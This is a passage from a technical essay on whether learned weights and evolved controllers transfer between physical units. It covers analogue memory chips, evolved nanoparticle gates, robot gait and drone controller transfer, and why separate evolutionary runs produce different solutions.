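Full conductance now represents only 4.5, so the same 1% error shifts a weight by 0.045. The program mixes the inputs by the same rule, so the output doesn't change. For example, inputs of 1, 0, 0 and 0 gave 8 with the old weights. After mixing, they become 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, and the new weights give 2.25 + 2.25 + 2.25 + 1.25 = 8. The output error falls in proportion, from 0.08 to 0.045.

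Mixing the weights by both input and output reduced the typical ratio of the largest weight to the average weight size by factors of 2.5 and 2.9 in two real networks. Karfakis and Gupta then simulated several models on resistive memory with 6-bit converters, one day after programming. The table gives the results for an image-recognition model, ViT-B/16, and a language model, Phi-4.

| Model | Digital accuracy | Analogue, unprepared | Analogue, prepared |
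|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 84.5% | 37.4% | 82.9% |
| Phi-4 | 74.4% | 27.0% | 72.2% |

This is the strongest evidence here against step 4 of Hinton's argument, but it has limits. The fall from 84.5% to 37.4% combines converter rounding, programming error, drift and noise, so much of it could be the same on every unit. The figures also come from a simulation, which includes only the kinds of variation its designers modelled. A fair test would load one prepared file into a batch of physical chips and compare their accuracy and how closely their outputs match, since two chips at 82.9% could still be wrong on different images. The claim of near-digital accuracy covers vision models and larger language models, but not small language models.

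### Calibrating each unit

Calibration measures a unit's errors and corrects them. The simplest corrections apply to a whole grid or layer. If drift has lowered every conductance by 10%, multiplying the output by 1/0.9 restores it. Karfakis and Gupta use one such correction per layer for phase-change memory, which drifts in this way. They also set one weight scale, one input range and one output range for each grid. A separate range for each column would correct more, but the extra circuitry would take up about as much space as the converter. These shared settings remove the errors that the cells have in common, but the network still has to tolerate the mismatches between individual cells.

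Designers can also reduce variation before and after manufacture. *PASS* (2024), which describes an analogue chip with a large array of artificial neurons, lists five measures. The designers made the amplifiers larger than necessary, because larger transistors vary less. They added circuits that cancel offsets automatically and digital controls for trimming the currents. They also corrected the remaining offsets when programming the finished chip and could adjust its supply voltage.

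The most thorough approach is to correct every weight separately. In the model above, an engineer could set one input to 1 and the others to 0, and measure the output, wᵢ(1 + dᵢ). After 100 measurements, she would know all the mismatches and could load wᵢ/(1 + dᵢ) in place of wᵢ. For a weight of 1 with a mismatch of +5%, she would load 0.952, and the chip would act as if the weight were 1. A unit with a mismatch of −5% would need 1.053 to behave the same way.

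Perfect correction isn't realistic, because writing the values introduces errors too. Wright and colleagues note that some memories need complicated feedback during writing to bring the value close to its target. But partial correction can make flipped decisions much rarer. If calibration reduces the errors from 5% to 1%, the output error falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the decision with a margin of 0.4 flips on about one unit in 30,000 instead of one in five.

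A calibrated file makes a poor master copy, however. If someone loads the first unit's 0.952 into the unit with a mismatch of −5%, that chip acts as if the weight were 0.905. The plain value of 1 would have given 0.95. In general, the copied settings combine the second unit's mismatch with a correction for the first unit's, so the typical error rises from 5% to about 7%:

√(0.05² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.071

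On the 100-weight controller, the output error is then about 0.71, and the decision flips on 29% of second units, compared with 21% for the uncorrected weights. In this model, fitting weights to one chip therefore makes them worse on others, as Hinton's step 5 requires, but only somewhat. An engineer can avoid the problem by keeping the original file and calibrating each new chip from it.

### Learning on the chip itself

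Training with the chip in the loop corrects for mismatches without measuring each one. The physical chip calculates an output, and a computer compares it with the correct answer and adjusts the stored weights to reduce the error. That error already includes the effects of the mismatches.

Suppose a single weight should produce an output of 1, but its cell has a mismatch of +5%. The weight starts at 1, so the chip outputs 1.05. If the computer lowers the weight by half the error each time, the weight becomes 0.975 and then 0.963, and the output becomes 1.024 and then 1.011. The weight settles at 0.952, the value that calibration would have found, though the computer never calculated the mismatch. With many weights, training corrects only the combinations of weights that affect the output on the training examples, so other errors can remain.

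Ulmann and colleagues explain why it is hard to move the whole learning process onto an analogue chip. Backpropagation usually needs dedicated circuits to carry error signals back through the network, and mismatches make those signals inaccurate. Doing this step digitally instead requires converters between every pair of layers. The weights may also drift during use, so the chip may need periodic retraining or recalibration.

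Equilibrium propagation is a learning method that avoids the backward signals. The network is a circuit that settles into a state of minimum energy for each input. It settles once with the outputs free, then again with the outputs pushed weakly towards the correct answer. Each weight changes according to the difference between the squared voltages across its own device in the two states. Both measurements come from the same irregular circuit, so nobody has to know what the irregularities are. Step 4 of Hinton's argument requires a learning method of this kind.

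A genetic algorithm also meets the requirement, because it needs only a score. It can configure a device that has no intended weights.

### A nanoparticle network configured by a genetic algorithm

Bose and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of a designless nanoparticle network into reconfigurable Boolean logic*, used a genetic algorithm to turn a disordered patch of gold particles into logic gates. A news report, *Researchers use disordered matter for computation, evolving breakthrough nanoparticle Boolean logic network* (2015), describes up to 100 particles, each 20 nanometres across, connected in no particular pattern by insulating molecules. Each particle acts as a switch, because an electron can jump to it from the next particle only if the voltage between them is high enough to overcome the repulsion from the charge already there. The switches work only in extreme cold, because at higher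 temperatures heat gives the electrons enough energy to jump anyway, so the experiment ran at about 0.3 degrees above absolute zero.

The genotype was a list of six control voltages, applied around the patch. Two further voltages were the inputs of the logic gate, and a current was its output. Mensing, van der Wiel and Heuer (2023), in *A kinetic Monte Carlo Approach for Boolean Logic Functionality*, give the fitness formula:

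F = m / (√MSE + δ|c|)

Here m is the gap between the average "on" and "off" currents, MSE is the average squared deviation of the currents from those averages, and c is the average "off" current, which should be near zero. The constant δ sets the weight of that last condition.

An AND gate, for example, should be on only when both inputs are on. Suppose the currents for the four input combinations are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and δ is zero. The average "off" current is 2, so m is 8, MSE is 0.5 and the fitness is 8/√0.5, or about 11.3. Currents of 1, 5, 6 and 10 would score about 3.2, because the "off" currents are more spread out and closer to the "on" current.

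The search almost always found a workable set of voltages within 200 generations, which took about an hour, and the same patch could become any two-input logic gate. Neither the paper's abstract nor the news report mentions testing one patch's voltages on another. The abstract does say that the method "works around device-to-device variations", which probably means that a new search on each patch finds voltages that suit it. That would produce the same function on different devices, but it wouldn't show that the settings transfer. Since the particles connect differently in every patch, there is little reason to expect six voltages from one to work in another. But the test would be simple, and without it the experiment doesn't show that evolved settings work only on the device where they evolved.

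Wilfred van der Wiel, one of the researchers, said in a talk for the American Physical Society that the principle carried over to other materials, including a network of boron atoms in silicon. This applies to the method of searching, not to a particular list of voltages. *Dopant Network Processing Units* (2020) reports that these silicon devices repeat their own behaviour well. After researchers switch a device off or use it for another task, applying the same voltages restores the original function.

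The same work describes a second way to find the voltages. The researchers measure how a device responds, train an ordinary neural network to predict those responses, search for good voltages on that digital model, and check the result on the device. This is relevant to Kleiner's two readings of mortal computation. If a digital model can predict a device's responses well enough to choose its voltages, the device's peculiarities had not been recorded but could be. An engineer could measure a second device in the same way and find voltages that make it do the same job.

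Newer devices may vary less. Kareem, Cassola and colleagues (2026) made silicon versions that work at room temperature, described in *Space-Charge-Driven Nonlinear Charge Transport in Silicon Reconfigurable Nonlinear-Processing Units*. Researchers had attributed the behaviour of earlier devices to electrons hopping between randomly placed atoms. Kareem and colleagues found that the useful behaviour of the new devices comes from a build-up of charge and doesn't require disorder. The build-up depends on the doping (the impurities that manufacturers add to silicon) and the surface treatment, which manufacturers can control much better than the position of single atoms. The team therefore sees potential for reproducible devices. That is a reason to try moving settings between units, but it doesn't show that the settings would transfer.

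Some evolved materials have no complete list of settings to copy. In *Evolution of Electronic Circuits using Carbon Nanotube Composites*, Massey, Kotsialos and colleagues (2016) trained a mixture of carbon nanotubes and liquid crystal to solve a simple classification problem. The training voltages moved the nanotubes, so part of what the device had learned was in the arrangement of the material. Saving only the final voltages would not capture that part. Repeating the whole sequence of voltages on a fresh sample might not recreate it either, since the nanotubes would start in different places. Duplicating what such a device has learned may be impossible in practice, because no digital file contains all of it.

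## The same controller in robots that differ slightly

Most robot controllers avoid the nanotube problem because a file holds everything they have learned, and digital chips of the same type will run it identically. But the hardware argument can still apply to a robot's body if bodies of the same design differ enough to change the robot's behavior.

### Where the differences come from

Some differences arise in the factory, where components vary in strength and sensitivity and sit at slightly different positions and angles. Others build up in use as gears wear and parts get damaged. A battery's voltage falls during a single run and recovers when recharged. Friction depends on the floor as well as the robot.

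Small differences can have large effects if nothing corrects them. A robot that sets off 1 degree away from its intended heading and drives straight will be about 17 cm off line after 10 metres. A lasting difference in motor speed is much worse, because the heading error keeps growing. If the wheels are 10 cm apart, the robot drives at 20 cm a second, and the right wheel turns 1% faster than the left, the robot veers left by 0.2/10 = 0.02 radians, or 1.15 degrees, every second. After 10 metres it has turned through 57 degrees and is 4.6 metres off line.

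### Feedback can correct a difference or amplify it

A controller with feedback measures the result of its commands and corrects the error. If the veering robot has a compass and its controller removes half of any heading error once a second, the error never exceeds 2.3 degrees. At that point, each correction cancels the 1.15 degrees that the mismatch adds every second. After 10 metres the robot is at most 40 cm off line. Nobody has to measure the mismatch, and the same file would work just as well on a robot that veered right.

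Feedback can't correct an error in the sensor it relies on, though. If the compass reads 1 degree high, the controller will hold a heading that is 1 degree off, and the robot will again miss by 17 cm.

Feedback can also make a difference worse. Let k be the controller's gain, which is the size of the correction relative to the error, and let g be how far a unit actually turns for each degree the controller orders. Leaving the mismatch aside,

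new error = (1 − kg) × old error

so the error shrinks only if kg is between 0 and 2. With a gain of 1.8, a unit that turns exactly as ordered (g = 1) goes from an error of 10 degrees to −8, then 6.4, then −5.1, and gradually settles. A unit that turns 20% too far has kg = 2.16. Its errors are 10, −11.6, 13.5 and −15.6, so it swings more and more wildly. A gain of 0.5 would have been safe on both.

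*Robustness analysis of evolutionary controller tuning using real systems* (Gongora, Passow and Hopgood, 2009) reports a similar problem with a small indoor helicopter. The researchers evolved its altitude controller with a genetic algorithm, testing each candidate on the helicopter itself, which they attached to a stand to prevent accidents. The stand was made of thin aluminium rods, and springs cancelled its weight. The only remaining difference from free flight was the inertia of the stand's small mass, which made the helicopter slower to respond. The genetic algorithm compensated with a high integral gain, a setting that multiplies the accumulated past error. When the researchers released the helicopter, its altitude became very unstable. It flew much better once they set that gain to zero.

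Feedback worked well in the four-legged robot built by Valsalam and colleagues. They reduced the top speed of its motors, as a low battery would. With a hand-designed controller that moved each leg on a fixed schedule, the robot lost coordination after only a 10% reduction because its legs couldn't keep up. With the evolved network, it still walked after a 60% reduction. The network received the angles of all four legs, so it could slow the whole gait and keep the legs in step. When the researchers started one leg half a turn out of position, the evolved controller corrected it in about two seconds, while the hand-designed one took more than 30.

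Both controllers used feedback, but the hand-designed one corrected towards a timetable that the weaker motors could not meet. The comparison included only one hand-designed controller, and Valsalam and colleagues note that slowing its timetable would have helped, although they thought this would be hard to do well. So the comparison doesn't show that evolution generally produces more tolerant controllers.

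### Evolved gaits at a lower voltage

In *Real-World Evolution Adapts Robot Morphology and Control to Hardware Limitations*, Nygaard, Martin and colleagues (2018) measured how weaker motors affect an evolved gait. They evolved gaits on a real four-legged robot at 14.8 volts, picked five, and tested each ten times at that voltage and ten times at 12 volts. The lower voltage cut the motors' speed and torque by about 20%.

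| Mean speed at 14.8 V (m/min) | Mean speed at 12 V (m/min) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.64 | −1.9% |
| 2.80 | 2.62 | −6.5% |
| 5.54 | 4.54 | −18.0% |
| 7.15 | 4.60 | −35.7% |
| 8.96 | 5.59 | −37.6% |

The slowest gait lost only a little speed, and the loss was not statistically significant. The fastest gait lost almost twice as large a share of its speed as the motors did. From watching the tests, the researchers thought the faster gaits had become unstable, so the robot stumbled or missed steps. The motors corrected their own angles, but the gait followed a set pattern and did not respond to a stumble.

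A gait is therefore more sensitive to differences in the body when it runs closer to the body's limits. Selection for speed pushes gaits towards those limits, and Nygaard and colleagues suggest choosing a more stable gait for a robot that will work in new conditions. They also evolved gaits from scratch at 12 volts. These gaits reached just over 6 metres a minute and did about as well as the originals at low and moderate speeds, using different leg lengths and movements.

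All these tests used one robot. They are a reasonable guide to the effects a run-down battery can have, but they don't show how much two fully charged robots of that design would differ.

### The reality gap

Engineers may move a controller from a simulation to a robot, between robots of the same model, or between robots of different models. Cloning usually means copying a controller between robots of the same model, and there is less evidence on this than on the other two.

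In *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot*, Cully and Mouret (2016) describe the "reality gap", the problem that solutions found in simulation often work badly on the real device because the simulation never matches it perfectly. They cite an experiment by Koos and colleagues in which a simulated four-legged robot walked 1.29 metres in ten seconds, but the real robot walked 0.41 metres with the same controller.

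Koos and colleagues reduced the gap by occasionally testing a candidate on the real robot during the search. Their program learned from the differences between simulated and real behaviour to predict how well untested candidates would transfer, and it selected for predicted transfer as well as speed. The resulting controller walked 1.19 metres in simulation and 1.09 in reality. The search took 200,000 simulated tests but only 11 real ones.

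Another approach is to build the simulation from the robot's own readings. Sensors of the same type can respond differently to the same wall, so a simulation that uses one formula for all of them may be slightly wrong about each. Miglino, Lund and Nolfi (1995) built an accurate model of one particular Khepera, a small wheeled robot, by sampling the world through its own sensors and motors. Adding a form of noise they called "conservative" to the simulation further narrowed the gap between simulated and real performance. Where performance still fell on the real robot, a few more generations of evolution on it produced good controllers.

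A simulation sampled from one unit could make the controller harder to copy to other units, because evolution can fit the weights to that unit's sensors. The noise counters this by making an exact fit less useful.

### From one unit to another

Hornby and colleagues (2005), in *Autonomous Evolution of Dynamic Gaits with Two Quadruped Robots*, ran an evolutionary algorithm on board two of Sony's robots. Their first gaits, evolved on a prototype, were somewhat sensitive to the robot and surroundings in which they had evolved. They then evolved more robust gaits on the next design, and Sony copied one of their gaits to the first consumer version of AIBO, its robot dog. Sony probably wouldn't have sold a gait that worked only on the robot where it evolved, but we can't tell from the product's release how much walking speed varied from one customer's robot to the next.

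Nate Kohl describes a later project that used three Aibos at once to learn a fast walk, without simulation. Testing on several robots makes the gait less likely to depend on one robot's quirks, as with the evolved circuits that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory tested on four chips. Kohl's lecture slides list "Does individualizing per robot help?" among the practical questions. If each Aibo walked clearly faster with a separately tuned gait, differences between the robots would matter in practice.

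To test this directly, researchers would load one file into several units and compare them, but they would also need to measure how much one unit varies from test to test. Gongora and colleagues found that the same settings scored differently each time they tried them on the same helicopter. Even with elitism, the best score sometimes fell from one generation to the next. At the end, they retested several of the best candidates and chose the one with the most repeatable results.

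Some robots are consistent enough to make the comparison easy. The fastest gait in the voltage experiment had a standard deviation of 0.13 metres a minute over ten tests. If a second unit were equally consistent, the standard error of the difference between the two averages would be

0.13 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 0.06 metres a minute

Ten tests on each robot could therefore detect a difference of about 0.12 metres a minute, or 1.3% of the gait's speed. Each test took at most about a minute.

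### From one model to another

Some careful experiments have tested moving controllers between robot models. In *Real-world Transfer of Evolved Artificial Immune System Behaviours*, Whitbrook, Aickelin and Garibaldi (2013) evolved behaviours on a simulated e-puck and then used them on the Pioneer. The e-puck is 7 cm wide, weighs 150 grams and has eight infrared sensors, while the Pioneer is 44 cm long, weighs 9 kilograms and has sixteen sonars.

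Each behaviour was a short list of whole numbers in a text file, specifying settings such as the speed, how often to turn and how sharply. The file gave speed as the rate at which the wheels rotate, so the robot's speed over the ground scaled with its size. A rate of 4.1 radians a second moves an e-puck at about 8 cm a second and a Pioneer, which has larger wheels, at about 39 cm a second.

Whitbrook and colleagues evolved five alternative behaviours for each of eight situations, such as an obstacle on the left. While the Pioneer drove, a program modelled on the immune system kept adjusting which alternative the robot used. The robot finished its task within the 15-minute limit in all 120 runs, 30 in each of three simulated worlds and 30 in a real laboratory. When the program chose by reinforcement learning alone, using only the scores the behaviours had earned, 4% to 17% of runs failed,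 depending on the world.

The behaviours transferred well, but only after some manual adjustment. Infrared readings rise as an obstacle gets closer, while sonar readings fall, so the researchers had to find new thresholds for "obstacle" and "collision". They also used trial and error to find a factor that made the Pioneer turn at the same angle as the e-puck. The factor was 1.575 for the simulated Pioneer and 0.750 for the real one. They suspected that the two differed partly because the simulation left out wheel slip.

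Whitbrook and colleagues report that in an earlier transfer, Floreano and Mondada evolved a network on a real Khepera robot for 106 generations and then moved it to the larger Koala, which its manufacturer had designed to make such transfers easier. The network needed another 30 generations of evolution to adapt to the new body, which took about 20 hours at roughly 40 minutes per generation.

The choice of design method also affects how well a controller transfers. In *Automatic off-line design of robot swarms*, Kegeleirs, Garzón Ramos and colleagues (2023) compared neuroevolution, which evolves the weights of a neural network, with a modular method that selects and tunes ready-made behaviours. They used each method to produce 60 control programs, 30 for a swarm of three e-pucks and 30 for a swarm of three Mercators, which are about three times as large. The tasks were gathering on a black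 spot, travelling between two kinds of area and exploring a grid, in arenas scaled to the robots.

In simulation, the neural networks did better than the modular programs on the robots they had evolved for, but the modular programs did better after the researchers swapped programs between the two models. With real robots, both kinds performed worse when moved, and the neural networks again transferred less well. They probably transfer less well because evolution can adjust a network's many weights to fit details of one simulated robot, while the ready-made modules leave less room for that. The best results came from running the design method again for the new robot instead of moving a finished program.

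None of this shows whether a controller copied from one e-puck to another would work. A Pioneer weighs 60 times as much as an e-puck and uses a different kind of sensor, so a controller that failed to transfer between them might still work on a second e-puck. A transfer that succeeded with new thresholds and a new turning factor also doesn't show that an unchanged copy would have worked.

### Training one controller for many bodies

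In domain randomisation, the simulator changes the robot's body or surroundings between tests, for example by making the frame heavier or a motor weaker. A controller that scores well across all the tests can tolerate that range of variation, so it should work on a real robot that falls within the range. This is the same method as the multi-chip fitness test, but it uses different simulated bodies instead of different chips.

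The idea grew out of adding noise to simulations. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* advises using too much noise rather than too little if the noise can't match reality, because with too little, a learning algorithm may exploit regularities that exist only in the simulation.

Making a controller tolerate differences between robots sacrifices some performance. In the steering example, suppose the units turn between 0.6 and 1.8 times as far as commanded. The table shows the share of a heading error left after one correction.

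| Gain | Unit with g = 0.6 | Standard unit, g = 1 | Unit with g = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 40% | 0% | 80% |
| 0.83 | 50% | 17% | 50% |

A gain of 1 is perfect for the standard unit. A gain of 0.83 gives the best worst-case performance, but it is less accurate on the standard unit and on the weakest one.

Triebold and Yaman (2024), in *Evolving generalist controllers to handle a wide range of morphological variations*, measured this loss of performance in simulation. They evolved specialists on one body and generalists on up to 64, using an evolution strategy that switched to a new body each generation. On the standard body of a four-legged robot called Ant, specialists had a median score of 1,482 points and generalists trained on 64 bodies scored 562, a 62% drop. (The paper prints these scores as negative numbers.) On a two-legged robot, Walker2D, the average fell from 2,420 to 843,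 a 65% drop. On a pole-balancing task there was no clear loss, since even the generalists typically got the best possible score on the standard pole.

In return, the generalists controlled many more bodies well, 112 instead of 14 on a common set of test bodies for Ant. Some of these generalists consisted of several controllers, because when progress stalled, the program set aside the bodies that the current controller handled worst and evolved another controller for them. With 64 training bodies, it produced an average of 2.3 controllers for Ant and 3.1 for Walker2D.

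The loss of over 60% occurred across bodies that varied far more than units of one model do. Ant's longest upper legs were 4.5 times as long as its shortest. A controller shared across a product line would probably lose much less performance if it only had to tolerate a few per cent of variation in motors and sensors, although Triebold and Yaman didn't test such a narrow range.

### Adapting while in use

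A controller can avoid some of this compromise by adjusting to the body it finds itself in. It can do so without changing its weights if it keeps a short-term record of its commands and their results. When a drone climbs more slowly than usual at a given power, for example, the network can treat it as heavier and order more thrust. Two drones with identical files would then behave differently inside so that they fly alike. (Learning that changes the weights is another matter, because the files themselves then diverge.)

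*RAPTOR* (2025) combines this kind of adaptation with very wide domain randomisation, with the aim of producing a single policy, or learned controller, for many different quadrotors (drones with four rotors). The training program varies their mass, size, inertia, thrust and motor delay, but links these properties in physically plausible ways, since choosing each one independently could produce a heavy drone with motors too weak to lift it. The policy is meant to adapt to drones that were not used in training, so it addresses differences between drone models as well as between units of the same model.

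*MAVEN* (2026) tested adaptation on a real quadrotor. One policy flew the same seven-waypoint course three times without landing while the drone's mass varied by up to 66.7%. In another test, the researchers replaced a propeller with a smaller one without giving the policy data on which rotor was weak. The drone still flew fast and safely.

*E2E-Fly* (2026) instead tries to get the simulation right before the first flight. It combines domain randomisation with system identification, in which engineers measure the real drone's properties and put them into the simulator. It also models sensor noise and compensates for delays, and it reports reliable transfer to real quadrotors on six tasks. The two main measures affect copying differently, because system identification fits training to the drone that the engineers measured, while randomisation makes the controller less dependent on that particular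 drone.

*Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) tested its trained policy in a second, more realistic simulator. Over 100 flights, the average deepest intrusion into an obstacle's space rose from 0.1 to 18.8 millimetres, with a worst case of 97.1. The researchers suggest training with slightly enlarged obstacles to allow for such errors, and that margin could also allow for small differences between drones. They then flew ten of the same test cases on a real quadrotor, with no intrusions. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because a policy that failed on a quarter of flights would still complete ten without failure about one time in 18.

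The MAVEN and navigation tests each used a single real drone, so they do not directly measure how much two units of the same model differ. Still, a drone that can handle two-thirds more mass or an undersized propeller should handle the much smaller differences expected between two new drones from the same factory.

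## Why a second evolutionary run gives a different controller

An engineer can copy one controller file to a fleet of robots. If she loses the file, she has to evolve another controller, and the new one will almost certainly have different weights, even if she uses the same robot, task and algorithm. It may do the job just as well.

### When a run repeats exactly

A run in deterministic software repeats exactly if its settings and all its seeds are the same. A run may have several seeds. *GA-Agent* (2026), a system in which a language model tunes a genetic algorithm that designs controllers, uses one random-number generator for the starting candidates and another for crossover and mutation. If an engineer seeded only the first, two runs would start from the same population and then diverge. *GA-Agent* also treats its language model as deterministic because it runs at temperature zero, but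 the model's output can still vary on a server that batches requests.

Using the same random seed can't make a physical measurement give the same result. Suppose two candidates have true scores of 10 and 9.5, and each test adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The worse candidate will score higher about 36% of the time. Averaging 30 tests of each reduces that to about 3%, but 30 tests on a real robot take 30 times as long as one. Once two runs select different parents, they diverge even if the random number generator keeps producing the same numbers, because the same mutation, such as adding 0.1 to the third weight, is applied to a different list of weights.

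### Early accidents

Runs with different seeds differ from the starting population onwards. In the toy example with four candidates, the most useful number was the −0.8 in candidate C. If the generator hadn't produced C, a number like it would have had to come from a later mutation.

The order of mutations matters too, because an early change can decide which later ones help. Suppose a robot has to avoid a wall straight ahead, and its fitness is the size of its turn in either direction. A single weight w sets the turn, with positive values turning the robot right, so the fitness is |w|. If w starts at 0, mutations of +0.3 and −0.3 are equally good at first, since either gives a fitness of 0.3. If +0.3 comes first, another +0.3 raises the fitness to 0.6, but −0.3 now brings it back to zero. The robot will end up turning right at walls, and the search can't easily switch to turning left because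 the controllers in between are worse.

Biologists call this dependence on earlier events historical contingency. Grant, in *Evolution loves history*, reported on a study suggesting that a major new trait may depend on many smaller mutations that a lineage has already accumulated. In Thompson's tone discriminator, either tone could produce the high output, a choice like the one between left and right, and a second run might have settled it the other way.

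### Drift

Chance also decides between variants that are equally good. Take a population of four controllers, two that turn left at a wall ahead and two that turn right, all with the same fitness. The algorithm picks a parent at random for each of four children. The children will all be of one type with probability

2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8

and after that the other type is gone unless mutation brings it back. If neither type has disappeared, the same thing can happen in the next generation, and sooner or later it does. This random change in how common the variants are is called drift. Without new mutations, a variant's chance of eventually taking over is equal to its present share of the population. A new variant that appears in one candidate out of 50, and is no better than the rest, will therefore disappear 98% of the time.

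Now suppose a run has to settle ten independent choices of this kind, each between two variants that are equally fit and equally common. Two runs make the same choice half the time, so they match on all ten with probability

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

On average, two runs match on five of the ten choices. If one variant in each pair starts with a 90% share, the runs match on any one choice with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and on all ten about 14% of the time.

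Both figures assume that the choices are independent, which requires crossover to keep reshuffling them. In a population of 50 with neither crossover nor mutation, each candidate's choices are inherited together, and drift eventually leaves only copies of one of the 50 original candidates. Two runs from the same starting population would then end with the same candidate about one time in 50.

### Neutral networks

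A real controller or circuit involves far more than ten choices. In *The evolvability of programmable hardware*, Raman and Wagner (2010) simulated grids of logic gates to explore how many different circuits can do the same job. Their main case had 16 gates, four input bits and four output bits. Describing such a circuit takes 52 numbers: three for each gate (its type and the sources of its two inputs) and four for the sources of the outputs. There are about 10⁴⁵ of these circuits but only about 10¹⁹ possible functions, so the average function has more than 10²⁵ circuits that compute it, although some functions have far more than others.

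Two circuits are neighbours if they differ in one of the 52 numbers. A neutral network is a set of genotypes with the same function in which mutations can turn any genotype into any other, one change at a time, without altering the function along the way. Whenever Raman and Wagner's random sample contained several circuits for one of the functions they studied, those circuits all lay on a single neutral network.

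To see how far the networks of circuits with the same function extend, Raman and Wagner started from one circuit for each of 1,000 functions and made random changes for 2,000 steps, allowing only changes that preserved the function. On average, the final circuits differed from their starting points in 98% of the 52 numbers that describe a circuit. Two circuits picked at random typically differ in 85%, so circuits with the same function can have even less in common than unrelated ones. Raman and Wagner also show two circuits in a smaller grid of nine gates that both perform a circular left shift, which turns 1000 into 0001, but differ in every gate and every connection.

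These walks show how different two solutions can be, but not how much two ordinary runs will differ. The circuits were small and simulated, and Raman and Wagner don't know whether the results hold for circuits with thousands of gates. But neutral changes seem to be common. More than half the neighbours of a typical circuit in their study computed the same function. *Robustness to Faults Promotes Evolvability* reports that 95% of genetic variations left fitness unchanged in digital circuits that an evolutionary search had already optimised.

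Drift along a neutral network affects which improvements the next mutation can produce. After as few as six neutral changes, more than two-thirds of the functions within one further step were ones the original circuit could not have reached in one step. But drifting one way doesn't necessarily put other functions out of reach. Raman and Wagner estimated the shortest distance between circuits for 5,000 pairs of different functions, and the median was about ten changes out of a possible 52. This helps explain how runs with quite different histories can arrive at the same function.

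### Crossing the winners of two runs

An engineer with good controllers from two runs might try to combine them by crossover. This can fail badly even when the two behave identically, because the units of a network can come in any order. The small steering network with hidden units P and Q has these two equivalent files:

| | First three weights | Last three weights |
|---|---|---|
| Parent 1 | P: 0.5, −0.2, 0.8 | Q: −0.3, 0.9, −0.6 |
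| Parent 2 | Q: −0.3, 0.9, −0.6 | P: 0.5, −0.2, 0.8 |

Both parents turn away from walls on either side. If crossover joins the first half of parent 1 to the second half of parent 2, the child has two copies of P and no Q. It turns away from a wall on the left twice as sharply as its parents, but does not respond to a wall on the right, because P contributes nothing there. Averaging the parents instead gives both hidden units the weights 0.1, 0.35 and 0.1, and the steering for a wall on the right is then +0.07, a slight turn towards it.

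This is the competing conventions problem, where a convention is one of the many ways to write down the same network. Uriot and Izzo (2020), in *Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment*, measured its effect on networks that classify images. They trained 200 pairs of networks from different random starts and averaged the weights of each pair to make a child network. On a set of photographs in ten categories, the parents classified about 40% of the images correctly, while the children classified 10% correctly, no better than guessing.

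Uriot and Izzo then showed both parents the same images, matched the units that responded most similarly, and put them in the same order before averaging. The children were now right 25% of the time. On a much easier set of handwritten digits, one version of this method produced children with almost no loss of accuracy. So part of the damage on the photographs came from the order of the units, but the parents had probably also learned somewhat different things that no reordering could match up. (They trained the parents by gradient descent, so the experiment tests crossover but not a complete genetic algorithm.)

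Some researchers have dropped crossover because of this problem. Others label the units, as in NEAT, an algorithm that starts with small networks and adds to them. NEAT gives each new part a marker of its origin and recombines only parts with the same origin. This works within a run because the candidates share ancestors, but two separate runs have no shared history to mark.

### Measuring chance, history and adaptation

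The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould asked how different living things would be if someone could "replay life's tape" from an earlier point. He thought they would be very different, but that nobody could do the experiment. Biologists have since done small versions of it with microbes.

Travisano, Mongold and colleagues (1995) developed a way to separate the three influences named in their paper's title, *Experimental tests of the roles of adaptation, chance, and history in evolution*. They took 12 populations of bacteria that had evolved separately from the same initial state for 2,000 generations on glucose. From each population they started three new ones, which lived on a different sugar, maltose, for 1,000 generations.

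The calculation is easy to follow with invented scores for robots. Suppose two controllers with different histories score 2 and 6 in a new maze. Each one starts three new runs, which finish with these scores:

| Ancestor's score | Scores of its three runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9, 10, 11 | 10 |
| 6 | 11, 12, 13 | 12 |

Adaptation is the overall change in the average, from 4 to 11. Chance is the spread among runs with the same ancestor, which is one point either side of their average. History is the difference between the groups, which has shrunk from 4 points to 2. (The full calculation also allows for the fact that chance alone would make the group averages differ a little.)

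Travisano and colleagues found that the bacteria reached similar fitness regardless of their history and later chance events. Their cell size, which was only weakly connected with fitness, depended more on history.

In *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution*, Wagenaar and Adami applied the same idea to digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. The organisms adapted quickly to new environments, but their history still significantly affected their fitness. Adaptation mattered most when the new environment was very different from the old one. When the two were similar, the organisms adapted more slowly and history mattered more.

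Bundy, Ofria and Lenski (2021), in *How the footprint of history shapes the evolution of digital organisms*, then varied the length of the history. They evolved ten populations from a single ancestor for an average of about 66,000 generations, in an environment that gave programs extra resources for performing any of 38 logic functions. They took the most common program from each population at three points: early on, one-fifth of the way through, and at the end. They used each of these 30 programs to start ten new populations in each of two new environments, for 600 in all. One environment rewarded the 38 old functions and 38 new ones, and the other rewarded only the new ones.

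| What they measured | After a short history | After a long history |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness, old and new functions rewarded | Adaptation had the largest effect, several times that of history, with chance in between | History had as large an effect as adaptation, or slightly larger |
| Fitness, only new functions rewarded | Adaptation had the largest effect, then chance, then history | Adaptation still had a larger effect than history |
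| Length of the program, either environment | Chance and history had similar effects, and adaptation had none that was significant | History had the largest effect and adaptation little or none |

The difference between the two environments was in the same direction for the descendants of all ten original populations. If both directions were equally likely, the chance of all ten agreeing would be 1 in 512.

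The results probably differed because programs with a long history already performed the old functions well. Where those functions still earned resources, the programs kept their earlier advantages and disadvantages and had less left to gain. Where only new functions earned resources, their fitness collapsed at first, and most of their final fitness came from what they evolved afterwards. This suggests that restarting evolution from an old controller will preserve more of its history if the new task overlaps with the old one.

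### When runs reach the same performance

Selection makes runs converge in performance when the score strongly favours some result and there are many ways to reach it. It has little or no effect on details that don't change the score, such as the order of hidden units, so these can differ even between runs with identical scores. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (2018), a review of replay experiments, reports that outcomes often repeat when described broadly enough. For example, different populations may have different mutations in the same gene. The review also finds that selection becomes less able to make lineages converge as they accumulate differences.

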